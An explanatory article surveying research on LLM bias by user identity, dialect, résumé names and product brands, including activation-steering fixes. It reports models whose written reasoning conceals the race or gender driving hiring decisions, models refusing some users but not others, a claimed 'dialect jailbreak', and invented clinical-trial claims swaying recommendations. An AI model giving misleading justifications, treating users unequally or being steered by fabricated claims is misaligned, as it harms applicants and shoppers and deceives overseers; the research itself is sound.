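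The researchers placed each conversation before a standard question, as if the same user had asked it next. They used Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B. The questions covered medicine, law, government benefits, politically charged facts and salaries. All except the salary questions had yes-or-no answers, and a doctor checked that the right medical advice didn't depend on the patient's demographic group. For each yes-or-no question, the researchers recorded the probability each model gave to "yes" and compared it across groups of users, controlling for the type of conversation and some other characteristics.

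Many answers varied with the user's identity. On the medical questions, Llama 3's answers differed significantly between Black and White users in almost half of cases. About 5% would differ by chance at the researchers' significance threshold. Differences can cancel out when some questions favor a group and others disfavor it, so the researchers also checked whether the answers consistently favored one group across all the questions in a domain.

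| Domain | Compared with White users | Compared with men |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to see a doctor | Both models recommended it more often to most non-White groups, but less often to people of mixed ethnicity | Qwen3 recommended it less often to non-binary people |
| Legal rights | Qwen3's answers favored Black users more and users of mixed ethnicity less | Llama 3's answers favored women and non-binary people more |
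| Eligibility for benefits | Less consistent than the differences by gender | Both models answered "eligible" less often for women and non-binary people |
| Politically charged facts | Both gave Hispanic users more liberal answers and Black users more conservative ones | Both gave women and non-binary people more liberal answers |
| Starting salary | Both suggested less for non-White users | Llama 3 suggested more for women, and Qwen3 more for non-binary people |

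The consistent differences were small. The largest salary gap was just over $400. In the other domains, gender and ethnicity shifted the log odds by around 0.1 or less. A shift of 0.1 would move a 50% chance of "yes" to about 52.5%. The researchers also picked the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, and those answers are the easiest to change.

The differences also don't come only from the way people talk. Some users may have stated their identity outright, and people from different groups may have discussed different things, which could affect a later answer. Kearney and colleagues didn't separate these causes. Most of the Black participants were from Africa, so the results for Black users may not apply to Black Americans.

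Women did better than men in Llama 3's salary suggestions, but worse in the experiment that The Next Web describes. The two studies used different models and requests, and one of them stated the user's gender. An operator therefore can't assume that a bias will favor the same group in its own service. Even Llama 3 and Qwen3 tended to favor opposite groups on the legal questions, although they mostly agreed on the medical and political ones.

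Another MIT study added typos, inconsistent capitals, or hesitant or dramatic phrases to medical questions and tested GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. Notebookcheck's *MIT study warns Chatbots more likely to discourage certain groups* reports that the style of writing affected the advice, and that the models more often told women than men to manage their symptoms themselves when the medical facts were identical. Changing the text in this way is closer to a true counterfactual test than comparing whole conversations.

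### Hedges and "we"

Small differences in phrasing can also affect how formal a reply is. Research on language has found that, on average, women use more hedges ("maybe", "I think"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), words like "we" and "our", and adjectives like "lovely" than men do. *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026) tested whether these features change what a chatbot writes.

The two researchers, from Johns Hopkins University, took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters. They had GPT-4 rewrite each one twice, once with features of language more common among women and once without them. One version might ask the model to compose an email, while the other begins "Let's compose an email together". Human raters judged that 57 of 60 rewrites still asked for the same thing, but they found the rewrites somewhat less realistic than real requests.

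GPT-4, Gemma 2 27B, Mistral 7B and a small Llama 3 model answered the requests. Replies to the version with hedges and "we" were generally easier to read, with shorter words and a lower school grade level. GPT-4's replies were also less formal for all three types of document. The evidence was strongest for emails and weakest for resignation letters, of which there were only 27. The paper also describes the replies as shorter, but the evidence for this comes mainly from GPT-4's emails.

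To compare the effects of wording and names, the researchers added an instruction to sign off with a common male or female name. The name had no significant effect on any measure, while the effect of wording was about as large as before. This is consistent with the OpenAI study, which found slightly simpler language for female names, because OpenAI had millions of conversations and could detect differences far too small to show up in a few hundred requests.

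It is less clear that the plainer replies are worse. A short, readable email may be better than a formal one, and someone who writes "let's" may prefer a friendly tone. *When 'I think' costs you* (Dobson, 2026) quotes Van Koevering as saying some replies were "so bad I couldn't believe the model would suggest it". But the main measures, such as word length, don't show whether a reply would work well in an office. In the paper's own example, the request beginning with "Let's" also got a chatty offer of help before the draft. If such openings counted toward the scores, they would make a reply look less formal even when the email itself was fine.

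The rewriting probably also exaggerates the effect on an average user. Hedges and words like "we" each appeared in only about 5% of the real ChatGPT text the researchers checked, and tag questions in less than 1%. A man who writes in the same style should get the same plainer replies, because the researchers changed only the text and had no information about the users' gender.

### Dialect

Spelling and grammar can signal a writer's dialect more strongly than a few hedges signal gender. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues showed in *Nature* that models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made negative judgments about people who wrote in African American English. When a prompt named Black people as a group, the same models produced comparatively positive stereotypes. Post-training seemed to have made the models less likely to express negative stereotypes when a group was named, but had much less effect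 when the prompt only contained the group's dialect.

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tried to separate the effect of a user's dialect on a model's answers from the effect of the user's stated identity. They asked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B to complete 2,219 unfinished sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. In some versions, the user claimed to be a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others, the user gave no biography and wrote the instruction in African American English, Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore) or standard American English. The unfinished sentence was the same in every version.

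Qwen never refused. With Gemma, claiming to be Black rather than White raised the chance of a refusal by 7.5 percentage points. Haq and Saldías also report that dialect brought refusals close to zero, which they call a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets around the model's safety training.

Their counts suggest a simpler explanation. Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 refusals were outright ones. In almost all the others, the model sidestepped the task, for instance by asking for the full prompt. Calculated from the number of sentences, the rates of these softer refusals were:

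- 28% when the user claimed to be Black
- 5% with the instruction in African American English
- 4% with the instruction in standard English and no biography
- 1% with the instruction in Singlish

African American English did slightly worse than standard English when neither came with a biography. So the biography mattered most, and the dialect had little effect. The model may have treated a message as incomplete when it began with a sales executive asking for help and ended in half a sentence. Singlish did reduce refusals, but the drop was in requests for the full prompt, which is little evidence about safety training.

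Answers to the dialect instructions were also slightly more negative about their subjects, and sometimes more direct. One answer about a former US congressman mentioned a corruption conviction, while the answers given with a Black or Singaporean biography referred vaguely to legal trouble. The average differences were about 0.02 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. Haq and Saldías wrote the dialect instructions with a language model's help, using a few well-known markers, so the models may have been responding to a caricature of each dialect.

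A study from Dalhousie University in Canada addresses a different problem with the earlier research. African American English differs from standard American English in both the race people associate with it and its social prestige, so comparing the two can't show which difference a model reacts to. Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji therefore added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, according to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026). Both are Nigerian, but the standard variety has more prestige. If a model rated only Pidgin speakers badly, prestige would be a more likely cause than race.

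Abdullah and Orji wrote 260 groups of sentences with the same meaning in all four varieties. Ten open-weight models rated the writers as possible tenants, neighbors and roommates, producing more than half a million scores for adjectives such as "reliable" and "shady". The models associated different dialects with different stereotypes. This is evidence of how models rate a writer, as a landlord's screening software might, but a chatbot with the same associations won't necessarily give that writer worse answers.

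Tests of a bare model may also miss how a finished product behaves. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) reviews existing methods for measuring dialect bias in language models and concludes that they are hard to adapt to chatbots built on those models.

### Do models infer who is writing?

A model predicts its reply from every cue in a message, so one explanation for the results is that it infers who the user is and replies in the style and level of language that suit that person and the situation.

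In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 neutral questions, such as what to know before going on a cruise, and asked them to guess the writer's gender, race, income and education, and whether the writer lived in a city. The right response was to decline, because the questions contained no such information. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 guessed almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. The models mostly guessed that the writer was White, urban and well educated, and most models guessed "male" more often than "female".

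But Panda and colleagues explicitly asked the models to guess. The same clues could still affect GPT-5's ordinary answers even though it refused to state a guess, and the other models may not make these guesses when someone just wants advice about cruises.

Researchers can get better evidence by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a property such as the user's gender from a model's internal numbers. Kearney and colleagues review earlier work in which probes recovered users' age, gender and ethnicity from conversations that a model had written to reflect those identities. The information is available to the model, but a probe can't show whether the model uses it.

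The evidence that models match the user's register is mixed. Claude 3 Opus's imitation of broken English supports the idea, as do the less formal replies to requests with hedges. But the requests with hedges and "we" were 7 to 60 times as polite as the other version, and the replies to them were no more polite. Bassignana and colleagues (2026) had four models complete Reddit and YouTube posts by people of different social classes, then compared the results with the originals on 94 measures of style. The models adapted their style only slightly, often produced a caricature, and imitated the upper classes better.

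Van Koevering and Field argue that the models did more than copy the style of the request, because the request's formality explained less than 10% of the variation in the formality of the replies. But most of that variation probably comes from differences between the tasks, such as a note to a colleague and a cover letter, so copying could still account for the smaller gap between the replies to two versions of the same request.

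The same experiment also casts doubt on the idea that the model must first infer the user's gender. If inferred gender made the replies plainer, a female name should have had some effect, since it is a clearer sign of gender than "maybe". A simpler possibility is that the model responds directly to the casual wording.

Van Koevering and Field looked for the two cues inside Llama 3.2 3B. A probe distinguished the two kinds of wording with 98.8% accuracy but identified the gender of the name with only 71.7%, where guessing would give 50%. Both cues were easiest to detect at the same stage of processing. In their summary, they take this as a sign of a shared mechanism, but in their detailed analysis they conclude that the model represents the cues largely separately. Each has its own *activation direction*, a pattern in the model's internal numbers that tracks a concept and that researchers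 can measure or alter. This fits better with the model responding directly to wording than with it responding to inferred gender.

Style alone can't explain why the facts in a model's answers change, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether a user's stated identity affects the information Llama 3.3 70B has or only the answers it gives. They trained probes to tell true answers from false ones using the model's internal numbers. The best probes were right 86 to 87% of the time for every identity, but the accuracy of the model's answers differed by up to 3.8 percentage points between identities. This suggests that the model still had the information but was less likely to give it to some users.

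Claude 3 Opus is a more direct example, since it answered questions for some users that it refused to answer for others. The probe result is less conclusive, because the average accuracy could stay the same even if the model's information became less clear on the questions where its answer changed. Zhang and colleagues also tested only stated identities in this way, so the result may not apply to users whose identity shows only in their wording.

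If the information is still there, hiding the identity from the model should help. Zhang and colleagues had a language model remove statements such as "I am Hindu" when they were irrelevant to the question. This reduced the differences between identities by an average of 77% across their three models and four benchmarks. Hedging and dialect are harder to remove because they can affect the wording of the whole request. Van Koevering and Field point out that users could have a model rephrase their requests first, but people who write this way would then have to pay for the extra tokens.

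## Résumé screening with an instruction not to discriminate

An operator that screens job applications with a language model can add an anti-bias instruction to the prompt. In simple tests from 2023, such instructions removed almost all the difference between groups. The difference can return when the prompt describes a real employer. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, measured gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points between Black and White candidates, even with an anti-bias instruction in the prompt.

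### Adding a real employer to the prompt

The two researchers used more than 110 real résumés from IT workers. They gave each one names and pronouns that suggested a Black or White man or woman, and asked the model whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt contained one of four instructions:

1. A reminder that discrimination by gender, race or pregnancy is illegal.
2. A warning that demographic details must not influence the decision, and that favoring historically disadvantaged groups is as unacceptable as disfavoring them.
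3. A request to check for hidden assumptions, such as whether a missing requirement is really necessary for the job.
4. A long statement on fair hiring, according to which favoring any race only replaces one bias with another.

The simple prompt gave no details about the employer. The realistic one named Meta, listed the job locations and included the text of Meta's public page about its culture. The table shows averages over the four instructions, calculated from the published data.

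| Model | Black candidates' lead, simple prompt (points) | Lead with Meta's page (points) | Candidates invited, simple prompt | Invited with Meta's page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | 87% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 86% | 53% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.1 | 8.9 | 84% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 80% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 75% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 93% | 83% |
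| Gemma 2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 95% | 80% |

Women also got more invitations than men, usually by a smaller margin. None of the four instructions was reliably the best. Under the second, Mistral's racial gap was 4 points, compared with 13 to 15 under the others, but Gemini's was 11, twice as large as under the third. Every reported test included one of the instructions, so the study can't show whether they widened or narrowed the gaps.

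One likely reason for the change is that Meta's page made the models stricter. With the simple prompt they invited at least three quarters of the candidates, which left few decisions close enough for a name to matter. Mistral Small and Gemma 3 12B cut their invitations the most and had the largest gaps, while the two models that still invited about 80% had the smallest. If strictness is the reason, the simple tests never showed that the instructions worked, because so few decisions were close. But strictness can't be the whole explanation, because under the second instruction Mistral invited only about a third of the candidates and still had a gap of 4 points.

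Karvonen and Marks also tested a rule to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. In these tests the model wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before answering. With Meta's page alone, the reasoning brought Gemini's gap close to zero, but GPT-4o still favored Black candidates by about 4 points. Adding the rule produced gaps of about 7 points for Gemini, 5 for GPT-4o and 8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which replaced Claude 4 Sonnet because the newer model rejected almost everyone. A gap of a few points is large when few candidates are invited. Under the third instruction, for example, GPT-4o invited 6% of White candidates and 13% of Black ones.

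Meta's page praises diversity, which might have encouraged the models to favor some groups. The researchers deleted the section containing that language, on accessibility and engagement, and the gaps stayed about the same. They also found gaps in the same direction with culture pages from General Motors and Palantir.

The individual figures are less certain than the overall pattern. Each test used only a little over 100 résumés, all from one field, and the prompts lacked a detailed job description. The error bars for the averages are also calculated as if the four instructions were independent experiments, but all four used the same résumés, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

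Karvonen and Marks also tested whether removing names would solve the problem. They took anonymous résumés and added one line about membership in a college's alumni network for tech workers. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly White (Georgetown or Emory). With Meta's page in the prompt, Gemma 3 12B and Mistral Small favored candidates from the Black colleges by about 8 points, and the larger Gemma models favored them by 2 to 3. A college also suggests prestige and region, so race may not explain the whole difference.

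### Reasons that never mention race

The models' written reasoning doesn't reveal the bias either. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o for words about race and gender, in settings where the decisions were clearly biased. They also had GPT-4o review the reasoning. Neither method found any mention of race or gender.

They then tested Claude 4 Sonnet in its reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem at length before answering. Its interview rate was 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black candidates and for female candidates. For 63 résumés, the decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and the model's reasoning contained no acknowledgment of either.

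In one example, the model evaluated the same military IT career under two names. It treated the skills as transferable and recommended an interview when the candidate was named Tamika Williams, but it cited the lack of experience at a modern tech company and recommended rejection when the name was Todd Baker. Each explanation is plausible by itself, and a recruiter who sees only one version of the résumé would have no reason to suspect bias.

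Most résumés contain something to praise and something to criticize, so a model can write a reasonable justification for either decision without deliberately hiding a motive. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more informative on tasks a model can't solve without working through the steps, such as hard mathematics.

The length of a model's reasoning may contain information that its wording does not. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) adapts the implicit association test, in which people sort words by pressing keys. People tend to respond faster when a familiar pair, such as men and careers, shares a key than when men and family do. The test uses this difference in speed to measure the association.

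Lee and Lai counted the reasoning tokens a language model used instead of measuring time. They told a model to sort men under "career" and women under "family", or the other way around, and then gave it a name such as Steve. In their example, the model used 64 tokens to put Steve under "career" and 192 to put him under "family". They ran ten such tests, each with 20 wordings. The models o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 8B used more tokens for the less familiar pairing in most tests. In tests on race and gender, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often used more tokens for the stereotyped pairing, probably because its safety training made it flag or reject that pairing.

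Because these models were following sorting instructions rather than making decisions about people, the tests don't show whether a model would treat a female executive worse. The ten tests also included pairs such as flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones, so extra tokens may show only that a pairing is rare in the training text.

Reasoning may even reduce bias. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports reductions of up to 91% on implicit association tasks in some settings, but the effect varied with the type of model and the kind of bias. In the résumé tests, a short written justification shrank the gaps with Meta's page, but the gaps returned when the employer wanted only the top 10%.

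### Correcting the model's internal numbers

Karvonen and Marks tried to remove the information about race that a model uses, instead of telling the model to ignore race. Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token it processes. The researchers looked for one direction in the activations that tracks race and another that tracks gender, then moved the activations for every candidate to the same neutral point along both.

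1. **Average the activations for each group.** They ran the model on short invented scenarios, such as hiring or credit decisions, that differed in the person's race. If h(x) stands for a layer's activations on text x, then r₊ is the average of h(x) for one group and r₋ the average for the other.
2. **Turn the difference into a direction.** They divided the difference by the standard deviation σ of each number, so that numbers that always vary a lot don't dominate: d = (r₊ − r₋) / (σ + 0.0001). The small constant prevents division by zero. Dividing d by its own length gives the direction u.
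3. **Find the midpoint.** The product r · u measures how far r lies along the direction. The midpoint between the two groups is b = ½ (r₊ · u + r₋ · u).
4. **Shift each activation to the midpoint.** While the model reads a résumé, its activations v become v′ = v − (v · u − b) u. The researchers made this change for race and gender together, at every token and in every layer.

For example, if one group averages 3 along the direction and the other averages 1, the midpoint is 2. The correction would move résumés at 2.8 and 1.1 to 2 and leave the rest of each activation unchanged. Shifting to the midpoint worked better than setting the value to zero, which left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

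The researchers tested the correction on the four open-weight models in the table. With Meta's page, the average racial gap fell below 1 point for all four. Across all their tests, the remaining gaps for race and gender were typically under 1 point and always under 2.5. The correction also reduced the gaps between colleges to about 2 points or less, even though the scenarios used to build it did not involve colleges. This is the best evidence that the models were reacting to race in the college test and not just to prestige.

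The limit of 2.5 points applies to averages over the four instructions, where gaps in opposite directions partly cancel. With a single instruction, the remaining gap reached 5.4 points, for gender in Gemma 3 12B, compared with 3.6 points without the correction. An operator would use only one instruction, so it should expect somewhat larger gaps than these averages.

Most models lost little general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, Mistral Small's score fell by 0.1 points, Gemma 2 27B's by 0.5, Gemma 3 27B's by 1.1 and Gemma 3 12B's by 3.7.

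The correction can also change how many people get an interview. Under the first instruction, Gemma 3 12B invited 43% of White and 56% of Black candidates. After the correction, it invited 72% and 73%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the removal of bias, but removing bias can't explain why both rates rose far above 56%. A company with a fixed number of interviews would have to adjust its prompt or cutoff afterward.

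This method requires access to a model's activations, so an operator can apply it to an open-weight model that it runs on its own computers. An operator that uses GPT, Claude or Gemini through an API would depend on the developer to offer the correction. The researchers didn't test the method on any of those models.

### Which groups the models favor

Whenever a realistic prompt produced a gap in these tests, the gap favored Black and female candidates. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) had earlier found much the same in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*. They took 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas, changed the names, pronouns and other clues to race and gender, and had eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, rate the candidates from 1 to 5. The models rated women moderately higher than men and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian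 candidates above White ones.

GPT-3.5 still showed the pattern when the researchers told it to follow anti-discrimination rules, and when they moved the job to a mostly White school district in West Virginia. A later version of the study covered 11 models and found differences that were often just a few percentage points, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where one of the researchers works.

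Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, found a significant advantage for White names in 85% of their tests and for Black names in 9%. Male names had an advantage in 52% and female names in 11%. These percentages measure how often a gap appeared, not its size.

Wilson and Caliskan used three embedding models, which match texts the way a retriever does, to select the 10% of résumés closest to each job description. The models didn't write answers or receive an anti-bias instruction. Their developers had trained them mainly to give matching texts similar embeddings, so post-training had less opportunity to teach them what people consider a fair decision.

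The result also depended on how common the names were. To imitate the US population, Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black names. When they used equally common names, the result reversed, with Black names favored in 52% of tests and White names in 22%. The first comparison is closer to what real applicants would experience, because Black applicants more often have names that are rare in training text, but the second better tests whether a model reacts to race itself. The 85% figure is therefore weak evidence of a preference for White people as such, although the harm to applicants with rare names could be just as real.

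The largest comparison suggests that the direction of the bias also depends on the model's release date. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in name, matched to real entry-level job postings. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, invited White candidates 2.1 points more often than Black candidates and men 1.9 points more often than women. A large field experiment with human employers found a gap of 1.6 points in favor of White names.

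Of the 13 newer models, nine favored Black candidates, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four had no clear racial gap. Most of the 13 also favored women, and the largest gap was 5.8 points, in Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant difference by race or gender.

Gao and colleagues think that post-training first reversed the biases that models learn from their training text and later brought the models closer to neutrality. Knowledge at Wharton also raises the possibility of overcorrection. This is plausible, but the evidence for a change over time is thin because it depends on a single model from 2023. GPT-3.5 also favored women and minorities in the teaching applications, though the two studies may have used different versions of it. Testing the explanation convincingly would require giving the same résumés to one model before and after post-training, which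 none of these studies did.

The task also seems to matter. *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024) found that when GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 chose among names for 40 occupations, both picked White women most often for more than half of them. Choosing between names may draw more on stereotypes about occupations than judging one candidate's experience does. The size of the gap also varies with the prompt. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, the newer models had racial gaps of at most 3 points. The audit's prompt named the company and location but had no culture page or top-10% rule, so a company's name alone may not be enough to produce the largest gaps.

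An operator that checks only average scores by race and by gender could also miss a penalty for a particular group, such as Black men. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which several leading models gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones. In Wilson and Caliskan's tests, the gap was most consistent between Black and White men.

In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster tested the free versions of eight AI platforms and found that some appeared unbiased only because they matched keywords instead of evaluating candidates. Adding a name, whether male or female, could also change a score, which a test that compares only named candidates would not detect. Claude's standard version rated an HR manager's résumé higher with either name than with the name redacted, while Gemini's standard version rated an underqualified candidate lower with either name.

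US law forbids hiring decisions based on race or sex, whichever group benefits. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI screening software, must face claims that its software discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Research on other models can't show whether Workday's software discriminated, because which group is favored depends on the model, the names, the task and the prompt.

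### Recommendations and the people who follow them

Most companies that use such software keep a person involved. In a 2024 survey, only 21% rejected applicants without human review. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether reviewers correct a biased recommendation. They had 528 people in the US choose candidates for 16 occupations, with simulated AI recommendations whose bias the researchers controlled.

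In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and all four were equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, which helped disguise the purpose of the study. Participants who chose only qualified candidates therefore had to pick two from one group and one from the other.

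Without recommendations, participants chose a White majority 49% of the time for high-status jobs such as nurse practitioner. That share rose to 75% when the simulated AI favored White candidates about as often as the embedding models tested in 2024, and to 90% when it recommended only White candidates. The share fell to 9% when the AI recommended only non-White candidates. Participants followed the recommendations in both directions, so a model that favors Black candidates could influence reviewers as much as one that favors White candidates.

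Following the recommendation was reasonable in any single round, because the candidates were equally good and the software's advice was a convenient way to break the tie. The bias becomes visible only over many decisions, and each participant saw just four sets of candidates. The effect might be weaker if the software recommended a clearly worse candidate, or if professional recruiters with more time made the choices. However, participants' own hiring experience made no measurable difference.

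The AI's recommendations influenced even participants who considered them poor. When the AI recommended only non-White candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were about 45% less likely to choose a majority of White candidates than they had been without AI.

Some participants took an implicit association test about race and status before choosing candidates. They selected people who didn't fit the stereotype for the job, such as Black men for high-status positions, about 13% more often. The University of Washington describes this as a 13% drop in bias. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect overall, but none of the individual comparisons was significant, so companies shouldn't yet rely on such a test as a remedy.

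Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring a human in the loop are not enough, because people can't adequately identify and correct this kind of bias. The study's participants saw only recommendations, without reasons. Adding reasons might not help much, because the explanations Karvonen and Marks examined never mentioned race or gender. A reviewer would have a better chance of spotting the bias in results for many applicants, or for the same résumé under two names.

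## Product and software recommendations that no advertiser paid for

Changing the brand on a product can test for bias much as changing the name on a résumé does. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to choose among ten skincare products with the same ingredients, price, rating and number of reviews. One came from a well-known brand, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names. A random choice would pick the known brand 10% of the time, but the models picked it in all 670 valid trials, in English and in Chinese.

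Whether this is bias is debatable, though it leaves a new company with no recommendations. Choosing a familiar name is a sensible way to break a tie between ten equal products, and many shoppers would do the same. But every product came with 5,000 reviews and a 4.5-star rating, so the unknown brands had a track record too.

### What a new brand can and cannot do

The rest of the first experiment tested how easily a product's advantages outweigh a familiar brand name. When an invented brand had clearly better specifications than the real one, the models chose the real brand only about 3% of the time. When the two products were identical apart from the brand, the models chose the invented one about 4 to 6% of the time. That share rose to 64% with a rating 0.1 stars higher, 67% with a 10% discount and 80% with twice as many reviews.

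Chu and Hou put the break-even point at 0.075 stars. They estimated this by drawing a straight line between the results for no advantage and for the smallest advantage they tested, so the true point could be anywhere between the two. The estimate is also an average across models that differed widely. With 0.1 extra stars, the invented brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 83% with Gemini, but only 22% with Claude. With larger advantages, it still won only about 42% of the time with Claude, so that model never reached the break-even point.

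The researchers also had the models rank ten products with good, medium or poor specifications. Specifications explained 82.4% of the variance in rank, position in the list 6.5% and brand 1.2%. These shares depend on how much the products differ. Good products came first and poor ones came last or nearly last, whatever the brand. With medium specifications, the real brand had an average rank of 1.5 and the invented brands 5.6. Competing products in a shop are often close in quality, so 1.2% probably understates how much brand matters there.

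Anker and Duracell also won every trial when the researchers repeated the first test with USB cables and batteries, so the preference for familiar brands doesn't seem to depend on skincare being hard to judge before buying. The models may instead be avoiding unfamiliar names. Chu and Hou argue against this because a small advantage is enough to overcome the effect, and because Anker was harder to beat than Duracell. Neither point rules out a mild bias against unfamiliar names. A comparison with small but real brands would test this better.

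The second experiment left the products identical and gave only the invented brand persuasive text. Claims of scarcity, warnings about skin damage and comparisons with expensive products hardly helped, and the brand won 10 to 13% of the time. It won 51% of the time with claims about satisfied customers and 73% with an invented clinical trial. The table shows how often the brand won with three levels of scientific-sounding claims, all made up.

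| Claim in the description | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input from dermatologists | 13.8% | 15.0% | 11.7% |
| Dermatologists as co-developers and a clinical trial with 120 people | 55.0% | 68.8% | 99.3% |
| A Stanford partnership, a journal article and an award | 8.8% | 92.5% | 100% |

Implausibility may have weakened the strongest version's effect on Claude, though three levels are too few to establish a pattern. Chu and Hou expressed a claim's value in stars by finding the rating advantage with the same win rate. If f(x) is the win rate with x extra stars, a claim with win rate b is worth f⁻¹(b) stars. The invented trial had a win rate of 73.3%, between the 64.3% for 0.1 extra stars and the 76.7% for 0.2, so it was worth about 0.17 stars.

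False claims can also lead a model to recommend a worse product. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built shopping lists in which one product met all of the shopper's requirements and the others each missed one. They then added a fake famous brand, a flash sale or a claim of 10,000 recent sales to one of the weaker products. Such additions often led models including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to choose the weaker product, although the models could identify the better one.

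In Chu and Hou's third experiment, several new brands cited the invented clinical trial at once, while the known brand kept a neutral description. With one such competitor, the known brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 20%. Its share was 55% with three competitors, 75% with six and 94% when all nine made the claim. The claim distinguished each new brand less as more of them made it, so the models went back to recommending the known brand. New brands with neutral descriptions received no recommendations in 1,414 trials.

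Chu and Hou compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does what is individually best and all end up worse off. The comparison doesn't quite fit, because the nine new brands as a group went from no recommendations when none made the claim to about 6% when all nine did. The neutral brands lost nothing, because the models would not have recommended them anyway. However, the first brand to use the claim loses its advantage once others copy it, and shoppers lose whenever they trust a trial that never took place.

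A product also has to reach the model before the model can choose it. When the researchers added a simple retriever that passed on only five of the ten products, the known brand was never among the five, and its share fell to zero. When the retriever passed on all ten, the model again chose the known brand every time. Commercial shopping tools use more elaborate searches, so the known brand may do better there, but an operator's search step can matter more than the model's preference.

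### Recommendations without a list

Many people ask a chatbot to recommend a product without giving it options to choose from. In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked six models for up to five brands of cordless drill, hiking jacket, coffee maker, cat food or boat cruise. They tested GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all without web search. Each model answered each question 40 times, which produced 1,200 lists.

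The main measure was the mean reciprocal rank, which is a brand's average score over all the lists. In each list, the brand scores 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, and 0 if it is absent.

DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi appeared on every list of drills, while Craftsman and Black+Decker appeared on none. No list of hiking jackets included L.L.Bean or Eddie Bauer. The models leaned toward premium brands for drills and jackets, but not for the other three categories. A list of five has to leave out some good brands, and DeWalt may deserve its place. The lean toward expensive brands is harder to justify, because the shopper didn't mention a budget or professional use.

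Fame was a poor predictor of how the cruise lines ranked. Viking did well and Disney Cruise Line was almost absent, although Disney scores higher on a market-research measure of how readily a brand comes to mind. This is compatible with the skincare results. A known brand easily beats an unknown one, but the big cruise lines are all known brands, so something else must determine which ones the models recommend.

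Malthouse and colleagues studied 82 brands and found that a brand's score correlated with its advertising spending, news mentions, online conversation, Google search interest and Wikipedia page views. In a statistical model that included all five, search interest was the strongest predictor, followed by online conversation, and advertising spending added almost nothing. Advertising may still matter, because advertisements can make people search for a brand, and that effect would then be counted under search interest.

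The sample may also understate how much a brand's fame matters. The researchers started with leading brands from market data and then added some that the models had named in early trials, so the sample could include small brands that the models favored but not small brands that they ignored.

The models did have information about the missing brands. When requests described a particular shopper, such as a home hobbyist who needed a drill for weekend projects, Craftsman appeared on 35.4% of lists. L.L.Bean appeared on only 5.4% when requests for jackets included similar descriptions. When requests used language from the brands' own marketing, the figures rose to 81.3% for Craftsman and 88.5% for L.L.Bean. Few shoppers would write that way, so a model can have information about a suitable brand and still rarely suggest it.

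### Popular names and larger models

Larger models know more about obscure things, so they might depend less on familiar names. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* with quiz questions, measuring popularity by Wikipedia page views. They kept each question and its right answer but changed the wrong options. In the hardest version, all three wrong options were more popular than the right one.

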